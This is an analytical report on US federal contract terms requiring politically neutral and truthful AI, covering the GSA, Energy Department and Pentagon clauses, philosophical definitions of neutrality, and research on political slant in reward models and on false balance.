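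The usual solution in government contracting is a flowdown, in which the main contractor copies the government's terms into its agreements with subcontractors. The Business Software Alliance argued that this would fail with LLMs because a small integrator cannot make a leading developer sign federal terms, and their agreement usually predates the government contract. The alliance also cited a letter of 11 June from three Republican senators, Roger Wicker, Todd Young and Ted Budd, who were concerned about contractors' liability for AI subcontractors with no direct link to an agency.

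By contrast, Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models that anyone can download, worried that the June draft might force the publisher of a free model to accept federal obligations even if it never saw any government data. Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

The Business Software Alliance also objected to the principles themselves. It argued that no vendor can guarantee accuracy, and that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague for an engineer to turn into a setting. It also argued that the duty to detect and reduce bias conflicted with the neutrality principle, which seemed to rule out filtering a model's outputs. This last argument is weaker than the others because removing a slant is not obviously the same as encoding one, although a company would have to guess which of its filters an agency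 might consider ideological. The association has a commercial interest in light obligations, but EPIC, the EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which do not, also told GSA that the neutrality requirement was a problem.

GSA accepted much of this. The Business Software Alliance had asked for a "commercially reasonable efforts" standard and got "reasonable efforts". Flowdowns now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia proposed. GSA fixed the cap on decommissioning costs at 25% instead of letting each contracting officer set it, though the Alliance had wanted the liability dropped altogether. But GSA kept its automated tests, and its clause still overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's commercial agreements. Contractors remain responsible for models they did not build, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026)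 points out that they may depend on the developer for information they owe the government, such as notice of changes to the model. Under the final clause, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". She told Will that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was "both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the CDT thought the shorter version left less room for political abuse but did not rule it out. He said an administration with an agenda could still read "objectivity" broadly and pressure a vendor.

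Tillipman also noted that GSA's options were limited while the executive order stood. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods connected with the Unbiased AI Principles if the government asks. An agency that orders a chatbot through GSA also remains subject to OMB's memo, which requires contract terms on both principles. Since GSA's clause no longer contains an express duty of neutrality, the agency may have to write one itself. A vendor could then face a much heavier duty under the agency's order than under the main contract.

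### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department's terms are much more demanding. The department issued a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" in a letter to its contracting officers on 8 May 2026, almost two months after OMB's deadline. The clause applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The department left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because it found the policy too complex to apply to research without further guidance.

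The Energy Department's clause comes closer than the order to a working definition of neutrality. It requires that a system's default behaviour not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. "Systematically" suggests a pattern across many answers, which an agency can look for, and "default" limits the duty to cases where the user has not explicitly requested a particular perspective. The order exempts judgements that the user prompted or can easily find out about. The clause keeps only the exemption for prompted judgements, so a vendor could not excuse a partisan default by publishing it.

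The terms set a stricter standard for neutrality than for truth-seeking. The contractor promises "reasonably designed processes" to promote accurate answers, so an honest mistake is not necessarily a breach. But it must "ensure" that default answers do not promote or disadvantage any viewpoint. Under a literal reading, even an accurate answer about vaccines would be a breach, because it disadvantages the viewpoint that they cause autism.

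Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and check again every year that the system complies. The government must approve the tests, but the contractor runs them, so it knows the questions, and it reports a summary on request. If the department finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense. Contractors must also include the clause in subcontracts at every tier, which the Business Software Alliance considers impossible when the subcontractor is a large AI developer.

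The letter also retains some older language. Its definition of algorithmic bias refers to the government's obligation to "serve all citizens equitably", and its impact assessments must consider civil rights. An official could follow both parts of the letter, but a model that treats political parties equally might still be less accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

### The Pentagon's templates

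The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect. Harper described three attachments: a form on which the office that needs the AI chooses how much disclosure to require, standard solicitation language on what vendors must submit, and terms for the contract itself.

The templates follow the original principles more closely than GSA's final clause does. MeriTalk reported that the templates make compliance a material requirement and extend it to subcontractors. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a notice. That gives a large developer time to investigate, but an integrator may spend most of it waiting for an explanation from the company that built the model.

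That burden might fall unevenly. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that officials could apply the broad language inconsistently and that it could deter smaller companies new to defence work. Military buyers can adapt the templates, which makes inconsistency more likely but also lets them ask less of a small firm selling a low-risk tool.

A recent statute may complicate the Pentagon's own efforts to pass contract terms down to subcontractors. As the Business Software Alliance explained in its comments to GSA, Congress has barred the department from requiring clauses in subcontracts for commercial products unless the clauses are on an official list. The bar takes effect only when the Pentagon publishes that list. The association cited the statute in objecting to GSA's clause, because military buyers also order through GSA.

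### A disputed answer, from complaint to termination

Suppose an analyst at the Energy Department asks a chatbot whether the government should subsidise wind farms, and the chatbot gives three paragraphs of arguments in favour and none against. The contractor, an integrator, built the chatbot on another company's LLM, and its contract contains the department's clause.

The analyst reports the answer, either to the contractor through its feedback channel or to the department through the process that OMB required. The contractor must keep a system for sorting and addressing such reports, and may resolve this one by correcting an instruction. If the report reaches the contracting officer, the department has to decide whether there is a breach. One lopsided answer is weak evidence, because the same model might give a balanced one if asked again a minute later. The clause covers systematic favour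 and material failure, so a careful officer would have someone repeat the question many times and also ask about subsidies for coal or nuclear power.

If the pattern holds, the officer can send a written notice of non-compliance. Energy's clause lets the department set the contractor's deadline for fixing the problem. Under the Pentagon's template, the contractor would have 15 business days to respond. It might accept the finding, or it might argue that the analyst's wording invited a one-sided answer or that the slant came from documents the department had loaded into the system. Either way, the contractor will probably need the developer's help, since only the developer knows how it trained the model.

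The contractor then has to submit a corrective action plan and carry it out at no extra charge. It cannot retrain someone else's model, but it can add an instruction to the system prompt to present the main arguments on each side of policy questions, which might take an afternoon, or switch to another LLM, which might take months. The department would want new test results after either change. It would also have to check that the new instruction had not made the chatbot give equal space to false claims.

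If the contractor misses the deadline or the fix does not work, the department can withhold payment for the affected work and suspend parts of the system. It can also record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations. Agencies consult these evaluations when they award later contracts, so a bad one may cost a company more than the original dispute. As a last resort, the department can terminate the contract.

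Energy's clause does not mention the decommissioning costs that vendors are supposed to bear under Trump's executive order. It only reserves other remedies under the contract or the law, so whether the department can recover those costs is open to dispute. GSA's final clause, by contrast, limits what the contractor would owe for the removal of its system, to no more than $500,000 on a $2 million order.

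A contractor that thinks the department was wrong can challenge the termination before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Judges would then have to decide whether the answers about wind farms were systematically partisan. If they found that the department had no good cause, the usual federal terms would convert the termination into one for the government's convenience, and the government would pay the contractor for the work it had done. An agency can also end the contract for convenience from the start, paying what it owes without having to show that the model was biased.

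## What "neutral" can mean

Executive Order 14319 does not define neutrality, so a judge asked whether a chatbot's answers about wind farms were partisan would need a definition from elsewhere. Political philosophers have argued about definitions since the 1970s, mostly when discussing whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' "conceptions of the good", meaning their beliefs about what makes a life worth living, such as a religion or a devotion to art. Their definitions also apply to chatbots, but some of their moral arguments do not, because a chatbot, unlike a state, cannot imprison people.

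### Neutral intentions, effects and treatment

Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) sorts definitions of neutrality by whether they apply to a government's intention, the policy it adopts because of that intention, or the policy's effects.

Under neutrality of intention, a policy is neutral if the government did not adopt it to promote one way of life or because it thought that way of life better. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped much of the debate, held a version of this view. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, quotes his hope that public policy would not be "designed to favor any comprehensive doctrine", meaning a whole outlook on life such as Catholicism. Patten objects that this definition is too permissive. A government might establish the majority's church only to make citizens readier to accept the state's authority,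 and the policy would count as neutral even though an official church is a clear case of favouritism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a stricter definition, which also forbids a government to favour one outlook as a means to some neutral end. The order's ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgements is also a test of intention and has a similar gap.

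Neutrality of effect requires a policy to leave rival ways of life equally successful, relative to some baseline, and almost no policy does. Even basic liberties hurt dull or unpopular ways of life, which would keep more followers if people could not leave. Patten takes this argument from Will Kymlicka, who defended state neutrality against its communitarian critics in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989). *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that Rawls also gave up on neutral effects, because schools and similar institutions inevitably make the social climate favor some ways of life over others. The idea works no better for chatbots. A model that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such a model "pathological".

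Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which is a test of the policy itself. The state must give rival ways of life equivalent help or hindrance, whatever the results. Suppose a town opens a field to any team sport. If many people play softball but too few play cricket for a match, the cricketers gain almost nothing, but the town has treated both groups alike. Taxing one group's goods at 25% and another's at 15% would not be neutral, even if nobody changed their habits because of it.

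This definition holds up best because an inspector can apply it without judging intent or predicting consequences. The paired-prompt test is based on the same idea. Its weak point is the word "equivalent", since two essays can't be compared in a common unit the way tax rates can be compared in percentages.

### Five working definitions for AI

Developers and researchers use at least five practical definitions of a neutral chatbot. These definitions lead to quite different answers to a question such as whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

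A model that declines to take sides on the minimum wage would reply that the question is for voters and Congress to decide. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes flat refusal from avoidance, in which the model instead supplies related information, such as the current minimum wage. Both keep the model's opinion out of the conversation but give users little help. Avoidance can also hint at a view, because quoting the current figure may sound like endorsing it. Refusal is even-handed only if the model refuses requests from both sides.

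Presenting both sides would mean a paragraph on higher pay for poor workers, another on lost jobs and higher prices, and no verdict. The two paragraphs need not be the same length. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, adapts Wikipedia's policy and defines neutrality as presenting all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". It matters a great deal whether the proportions follow public or expert opinion, because voters might split evenly on a policy that most economists oppose, or the reverse.

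Treating mirrored requests alike means that if one user wants a speech in favour of a $15 minimum wage and another wants a speech against it, both should get equally willing and competent help. This is close to neutrality of treatment, and to the argument in Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* that neutrality matters between persons rather than between views. But the rule compares pairs of answers, so it settles little when a user asks whether Congress should raise the wage. Fisher and colleagues' formal definition of uniform neutrality requires only that the answer stay roughly the same whatever the model knows about the user, so a model that told everybody to support the increase would meet it.

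If 60% of Americans supported a $15 minimum wage, a model that matched public opinion might support it in 60% of conversations, or give supporters 60% of the space in each one. Researchers often compare models' answers with opinion surveys, but Stray and colleagues point out that nobody in that literature argues that the spread of public opinion is neutral. Poll results also change with the news and the wording of the question. *Justice After Identity* (2026) considers whether a model that has absorbed so many outlooks could offer a "view from everywhere", or merely averages its training text and repeats the standpoint of dominant institutions.

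Finally, a model could follow the user's stance. A union organiser would get the case for a $15 minimum wage, and a restaurant owner worried about wages would get the case against. Fisher and colleagues call this reflective neutrality, after therapists who stay neutral by repeating a patient's thoughts back. The developer favours nobody, because the model agrees with every user, but each answer is one-sided and may harden the user's beliefs. A model that doesn't know the user's politics also can't apply this definition without guessing.

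Some of these definitions contradict each other. If the organiser and the restaurant owner type the same question, uniform neutrality requires the same answer for both, while reflective neutrality requires opposite answers. Declining to take sides conflicts with a more recent standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses a flowchart, based on interviews with senior experts, that applies a different test to each type of prompt. Under it, a model that writes the organiser's speech is neutral, and a model that refuses to engage with the requested perspective fails, even if it would also have refused the restaurant owner. If a contract requires a model to be "neutral" without defining the term, the same model could therefore pass one agency's test and fail another's.

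### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Some philosophers think the problem with neutrality goes beyond choosing a definition. In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa (2010) defends an argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who defined neutrality as helping or hindering the parties to a conflict equally. Raz imagined Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay trades with neither, but it could supply a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. If it starts to do so after the fighting begins, most people would say it is no longer neutral. But if withholding the goods counts as hindering the country that needs them, refusing to supply them isn't neutral either. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline used to measure help, and Raz held that there are always rival baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

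Fisher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI, arguing that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. On the minimum wage, that would presumably be whoever benefits from leaving the law alone. The argument seems more persuasive about states than about chatbots, because users can look elsewhere when a chatbot doesn't take a position, but they are still bound by the old wage when a legislature doesn't act.

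The argument is stronger when the model does answer, because it then has to make choices that nobody can make neutrally:

- **Topics.** An answer that opens with poverty points the reader one way, and an answer that opens with small businesses points the other way. The model must also decide whether a question is open at all. Fisher and colleagues expected direct answers about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but an older Claude model offered several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases.
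- **Words.** Supporters talk about a "living wage" and opponents about a "government mandate". "Wage floor" sounds more neutral, but mostly to economists.
- **Sides.** A debate between $15 and the current figure leaves out people who want $25, people who want each state to decide, and people who want no minimum wage at all.
- **A centre.** A moderate position is still a position. A model that recommends a compromise figure has sided with the people who wanted that compromise.

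Iwasa makes the last point with an arithmetic example, adapted here to dollars. If one person wants a minimum wage of $8 and another wants $16, then $12 is equally far from both. If a third person wants $12, that figure matches their preference exactly but is still $4 away from each of the others. No figure is equally far from all three, and with millions of people the chance of finding one is practically zero.

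Neutrality also rests on values that some people reject. Fisher and colleagues give tolerance and civility as examples. Rudisill cites a strict "Calvinistic theory", described by John Stuart Mill, in which all human good consists of obedience to God. Someone who believes this has no reason to want a state that accommodates unbelievers, so a state that accommodates everyone is siding against that person.

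Fisher and colleagues also doubt that anyone could confirm perfect neutrality if it existed, because nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict an answer's consequences. Even a model that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer.

### How the centre moves

The minimum wage also shows how much the centre depends on time and place. In 1923 the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, DC, and it did not clearly accept such laws until 1937. A balanced answer in 1925 would have had to include the view that any legal minimum was unconstitutional. In 1938 Congress set the first national minimum, at 25 cents an hour, and since then the main argument has been about the amount.

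In Britain, the Conservatives opposed the national minimum wage that a Labour government introduced in 1999. In 2016 a Conservative government introduced a higher rate for older workers and called it the National Living Wage. Sweden has no legal minimum wage, and its trade unions are among the firmest opponents of one because they prefer to set pay through collective bargaining. A chatbot that applied American political alignments to Sweden would wrongly describe its unions as supporters of a legal minimum wage.

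Political traditions also vary by country and over time. Nagel, in *Rawls and Liberalism*, places Rawls's theory closer to European social democracy than to any mainstream movement in the United States. He also describes how liberalism began with a concern for personal freedom and political equality and later expanded to cover social and economic conditions. "Liberal" therefore meant something different in John Locke's time, and a model cannot treat the middle of the spectrum as fixed.

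Even within one country and year, political opinions may not fall along a single spectrum. Stray and colleagues analysed Americans' positions on 20 issues and found a main liberal-conservative axis, but opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to it. A model could therefore be at the centre of that axis and still be well off-centre on unions.

A US agency can reduce the problem by stating that it defines neutrality relative to the current range of American opinion. That is a reasonable choice for a chatbot that serves Americans, but the agency would have to revisit it during a long contract.

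### Whether a rule can ask only for less slant

A rule that requires less slant can still make sense even if perfect neutrality is impossible, just as laws against bribing judges make sense although no judge is perfectly impartial. Fisher and colleagues take this view, quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads the same book by Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two readings are partly compatible, because people can measure degrees of neutrality once they agree on a baseline, and Raz doubted that they could justify the baseline.

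In many cases the baseline hardly matters. A model that writes speeches for one party and refuses the other is more slanted than a model that writes both, on almost any definition, and a government can forbid such one-sided refusals without a theory of perfect neutrality. Other cases are harder because the answer depends on how neutrality is measured. Iwasa notes that a state could come closer to neutrality by choosing a figure absurdly far from what anyone wants. In the dollar example, a minimum wage of $1,000 an hour would be $992, $988 and $984 away from the three people's wishes. The ratios between those distances are close to 1, so by that measure $1,000 is more neutral than $12. But $12 is more neutral if the measure is the difference between the largest and smallest distances, which is $4 for $12 and $8 for $1,000. A rule that required only "less slant" would leave open which measure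 to use.

Stray and colleagues offer a definition that avoids the absurd result. They treat neutrality as a way to keep the trust of people who disagree, so they measure approval. Let s₁ and s₂ be an answer's average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on each side of an issue. They first discard any answer if another gets higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. The first step would discard a wage of $1,000, since all three people would prefer $12.

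They tested the definition on 7,434 Americans, who rated answers about 20 issues, including the $15 minimum wage. One type of answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. It qualified as the neutral answer on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. People on the conservative side gave it an average approval of 0.68 and people on the liberal side gave it 0.69, less than 10% below what people gave to answers that simply agreed with them.

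This is good evidence that opponents on an issue can often accept the same answer, which matters more to an agency than whether the answer is neutral in Raz's sense. The approach worked less well on the most bitter subjects. On abortion, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when the answer included the other side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

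Approval also differs from fairness and truth. The researchers expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave that for later studies to confirm. They also chose the two sides of each issue themselves. For future work, they suggest choosing positions by group size. If an answer has room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population gets one. People who want to abolish the minimum wage would then be included if there were enough of them, regardless of how good their arguments were.

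Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality instead of choosing a single definition. They rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on control because it ignores what the individual user wants. Besides the techniques already described, they suggest labelling biased answers, publishing a system's known biases, and having many models with different leanings for users to compare.

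The US order accepts disclosure as a way to comply with part of its neutrality principle, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias. Fisher and colleagues also observe that variety between models depends on developers making different choices. A purchasing rule that pushed every vendor towards one standard could therefore make each model more balanced but leave the public with less choice.

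Patten's work suggests an answer to the complaint that neutrality rests on values of its own. Patten treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people can adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Similarly, a government could require even-handed chatbots because citizens of every party pay for them, even if that reason is not politically neutral. Patten adds that the duty to be neutral is strong but not absolute, and that it does not extend to outlooks that would deny others the same fair chance to live by their own beliefs.

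A narrower rule may be easier to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Steven Wall's principle that a state that promotes ways of life must be neutral only between those that cannot be ranked by reason as better or worse. Applying it to chatbots would require balance on whether to raise the minimum wage, where people weigh jobs against pay differently, but not on what the minimum wage currently is. Someone would still have to decide which disputes cannot be settled by reason, and political opponents often disagree about that too.

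## Where truthfulness and neutrality conflict

Executive Order 14319 requires a model to be both truthful and neutral but does not rank the two principles. Usually a model can be both. If a user asks when the federal minimum wage last rose, the correct answer, 2009, favours nobody. A model that leaves out good studies supporting one side of a debate breaches both principles, and adding them fixes both faults.

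An answer can also contain only true sentences and still be slanted. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several ways this happens, such as selecting facts that suit one narrative, omitting background, and presenting a group's most embarrassing members as typical. A model could describe a protest movement accurately but mention only its arrests. A fuller answer would solve that problem too. Truthfulness and neutrality do conflict when one side of a political dispute is wrong about the facts, because a truthful model then has to contradict that side.

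### Facts, contested evidence and values

How a model should respond to a political question depends on the kind of question. Some questions have a settled answer because the evidence is so strong that informed people of any party should accept it. On others, current studies disagree, but better data could settle the matter. Still others depend on value judgements, and people would still disagree about those even if they agreed on all the evidence.

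| Kind of question | A claim more common on the left | A claim more common on the right | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled fact** | American women earn about a fifth less than men for doing the same job | Massive fraud decided the 2020 presidential election | State that the claim is false and explain why |
| **Contested evidence** | A $15 minimum wage would cost hardly any jobs | Corporate tax cuts substantially raise ordinary workers' pay | Give the range of findings and explain which studies are stronger |
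| **Value judgement** | Rich countries should accept more refugees, even at some cost to their own citizens | The law should protect a fetus from conception | Set out the main positions and the reasons for them without choosing one |

The claim about women's pay misuses a real statistic. The gap of roughly a fifth is between all women and all men who work full time, whatever their jobs, and it shrinks considerably when researchers compare people doing similar work. People disagree about how much of the remaining gap comes from discrimination, and whether the government should close it is partly a value judgement. A short conversation about pay may therefore need all three responses.

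A model cannot tell from a question's topic alone whether a balanced answer is appropriate. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that models almost always obeyed an instruction to answer yes or no, but sometimes gave balanced answers on abortion and LGBT rights instead. Balance suits the question of whether abortion should be legal, but not the question of whether it causes breast cancer, because large studies have found that it does not.

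### When one side makes more false claims

If one party's supporters make more false claims, a model that applies the same standard to everyone will correct them more often. Anyone who counts the corrections may conclude that the model is partisan.

On the social network X, users can attach notes to posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*, found that Republicans had written two thirds of the flagged posts in the sample. A politically diverse group of users rated 10% of the notes on Republican posts as helpful, compared with 7% of those on Democratic posts, so partisan flagging probably does not explain the whole gap. But users choose which posts to flag, so the figures do not show what share of each party's posts is misleading.

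AI fact-checkers show a similar pattern. *@Grok Is This True?* covers almost 1.7 million requests that X users made to two chatbots, Perplexity and xAI's Grok, in 2025. Both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, although xAI has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. But on a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

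If a model corrects one party's claims more often than the other's, that is weak evidence of bias and weak evidence that the party lies more. An agency would learn more by checking whether the model applies the same standard of evidence to both sides. If the agency instead required equal numbers of corrections, the model might have to overlook some errors or invent others.

### The 2024 study of reward models

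In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested whether training for truth alone would produce a political slant. They studied reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the developer can adjust a chatbot to give higher-scoring ones. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models were tiny by current standards.

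The researchers trained reward models on four datasets to score true statements higher than false ones. FEVER contains facts from Wikipedia about people, places and other subjects. SciQ contains science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit false answers from models. The researchers used GPT-4 and Gemini to generate the fourth dataset of 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods. They used three sizes of Pythia, an open model, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They trained each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset five times, on different portions of the data.

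They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually showed a bigger gap. The gap was especially large on climate, energy and labour unions, but reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

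Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the slant. One was that the training data contained political material, but they found it in only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and the slant remained after they removed it. The other was that false statements and right-leaning statements might share a style, such as using "not" more often, which could lead a model to confuse the two. A simple program that looked only at sequences of up to three words showed a similar slant when trained on the AI-written facts, but its results did not clearly match the models' on the other datasets. The researchers did not settle on a cause, though they suggested that models may learn during their initial training which issues are politicised.

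In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff cites this result to argue that honest models must lean left. He points out that people on the far right are more likely to deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, so an honest model will contradict them more often. That is a fair point about settled facts, but many of the statement pairs contain no factual dispute. One pair sets a woman's right to choose an abortion against a ban on abortion, and training on science questions cannot teach a model which of those is true. A reward model that prefers one must be responding to something other than truth. The study behind the result also had no matched group of models trained for a different purpose, so it cannot show that the truthfulness data caused the slant.

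Some later research suggests that the slant was already in the models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text used to train a larger Pythia model and found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. However, the correlation between the documents' positions and that model's answers was not statistically significant. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed that reward models keep some values from the language model they are built on, even when their later training is identical. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom".

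Truthfulness data may not be the only training data that changes how models score on political tests. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks such as summarising also changed models' scores.

The link between size and slant has some independent support, since *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger chatbots leaned further left on a German election questionnaire. But the direction of the slant can depend on the test. Fulay and colleagues also found that three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human ratings, all leaned left. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models, apparently including two of those three, with answers to American opinion surveys. The models best matched the opinions of less-educated people in the South, which is unexpected given Fulay and colleagues' finding.

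In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained classifiers on uncontroversial facts to detect from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true. When they applied the classifiers to politically disputed claims, most of the liberal claims registered as true, with a median probability of 86% on one classifier. After they told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median fell well below 50%. Some liberal claims on such subjects are correct, including the claim that there was no massive fraud in the 2020 election. But a reliable measure of truth would not change with the role a model was playing, so an agency could not use these classifiers to decide which side was right.

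### The concepts the order lists as DEI

The preamble to Trump's order names five concepts whose "incorporation" into AI counts as DEI. Each combines empirical claims, which evidence can support or undermine, with normative claims about what people ought to do.

| Concept | Empirical claim | Normative claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconscious bias** | People have associations about race or sex that affect how they treat others without their noticing | Employers should correct for these associations |
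| **Systemic racism** | Ordinary rules and institutions can produce racial disparities that nobody intends | These disparities are unjust, and society should remedy them |
| **Intersectionality** | Black women can face discrimination that neither Black men nor white women face | Law and policy should take such combinations into account |
| **Critical race theory** | American law has helped to maintain racial inequality, even since the civil rights era | Treating people alike regardless of race is not enough for justice |
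| **"Transgenderism"**, a term many transgender people consider hostile | Some people have a lasting sense of gender that differs from their sex at birth | Others should recognise that gender, for example when choosing pronouns |

Some of the empirical claims have stronger evidence than others. Field experiments have repeatedly found that American employers respond less often to applicants with typically Black names than to equally qualified applicants with typically white ones. This is good evidence of discrimination, but it does not show that the discrimination is unconscious. Tests of unconscious associations only weakly predict how an individual will behave.

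*The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) gives an example of systemic racism in an algorithm that many American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost rather than how ill the patient was. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, it gave them less help than equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have nearly tripled the share of Black patients who received extra support. Researchers could measure the disparity, which could arise without anyone intending it.

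The best case for treating the concepts as ideology is that they combine an explanation with a moral judgment. If a user asks why two racial groups have different average incomes and the model replies "systemic racism", it has chosen one explanation over others, such as differences in age or education, and implied that somebody owes a remedy. A conservative could accept the hospital study and still reasonably object to that answer. A model that attributed every case of poverty to personal irresponsibility would have the same fault.

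Smith argues the opposite, that the administration recasts work on measurable bias as ideological interference. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the listed concepts, and the model would then give worse answers about the hospital algorithm. That would also be a fault under the order, because its preamble describes suppressing facts about race or sex as a problem. The list is also one-sided, since it includes no conservative concept that mixes facts and values in the same way.

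Both arguments have merit, but neither justifies treating a whole concept as true or as dogma. A model should be able to explain what intersectionality means and report the evidence for it without assuming that the user accepts its moral conclusions. The word "incorporation" does not distinguish between explaining a concept and relying on it. The preamble imposes no duties by itself, but Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks has said the order is aimed mainly at DEI, so officials may use the list to decide what counts as ideological.

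### False balance and experts' values

A vendor worried about seeming partisan might have its model present two sides of everything. This leads to false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Its example is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it was fine for others to keep questioning it. The paper traces this to a respectable journalistic habit of letting readers decide, which works for opinions but not for facts. It also cites evidence that a false claim can sway readers even when the same article corrects it.

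Models do not necessarily drift into false balance on their own. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined three models and found that none moved towards it when users expressed scepticism about science. Llama roughly tripled its use of language asserting a scientific consensus, while Mistral barely changed. Contract terms could still cause false balance, especially ones as strict as the Energy Department's neutrality clause.

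The opposite fault is to present the values of most experts as facts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but their training did not equip them to judge how much lost schooling was worth accepting in return. Similarly, most economists think rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, but that does not settle whether protecting existing tenants is worth the smaller supply. A model would make this mistake if it answered "experts agree that schools should close" or "economists agree that rent control is wrong".

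Hagendorff comes close to this fault himself. He cites research linking left-leaning governments to lower inequality, lower military spending and better public health, and concludes that their policies tend to be preferable under ethical theories that prioritise avoiding harm. Someone who cares more about economic freedom or military strength could accept all these findings but reject those theories.

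A model can avoid both faults by separating the evidence from the policy choice. On rent control, it could state what most economists believe about the effect on supply, explain where studies disagree about the size of that effect, and then describe the choice between favoring existing tenants and favoring people looking for a home. The answer would present the evidence as one-sided where it is, but leave the choice to the user.

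### Whether admitting uncertainty is enough

The order requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This can resolve the conflict when the evidence is contested. For example, a model that gives a range of estimates for the jobs lost to a $15 minimum wage is more truthful than one that gives a single figure, and usually more neutral.

The duty helps much less with value judgements. Better data would not settle every disagreement about abortion, so a model that called the answer "uncertain" would misdescribe the dispute. OMB's memo comes closer to covering these questions, because what it says about system prompts extends to matters of interpretation. The duty should not apply to settled facts, but someone has to decide which information is "reliable". A person who believes that fraud decided the 2020 election can point to websites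 that contradict the official result. A model that treats those websites as reliable must express doubt about the election, but that person will call the model biased if it rejects them.

A general instruction to hedge does not solve this. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt instructing the model to hedge and consider all perspectives in the documents it receives. That would be sensible for two good studies with different results, but it gives no guidance when one document is a careful study and the other is a rumour.

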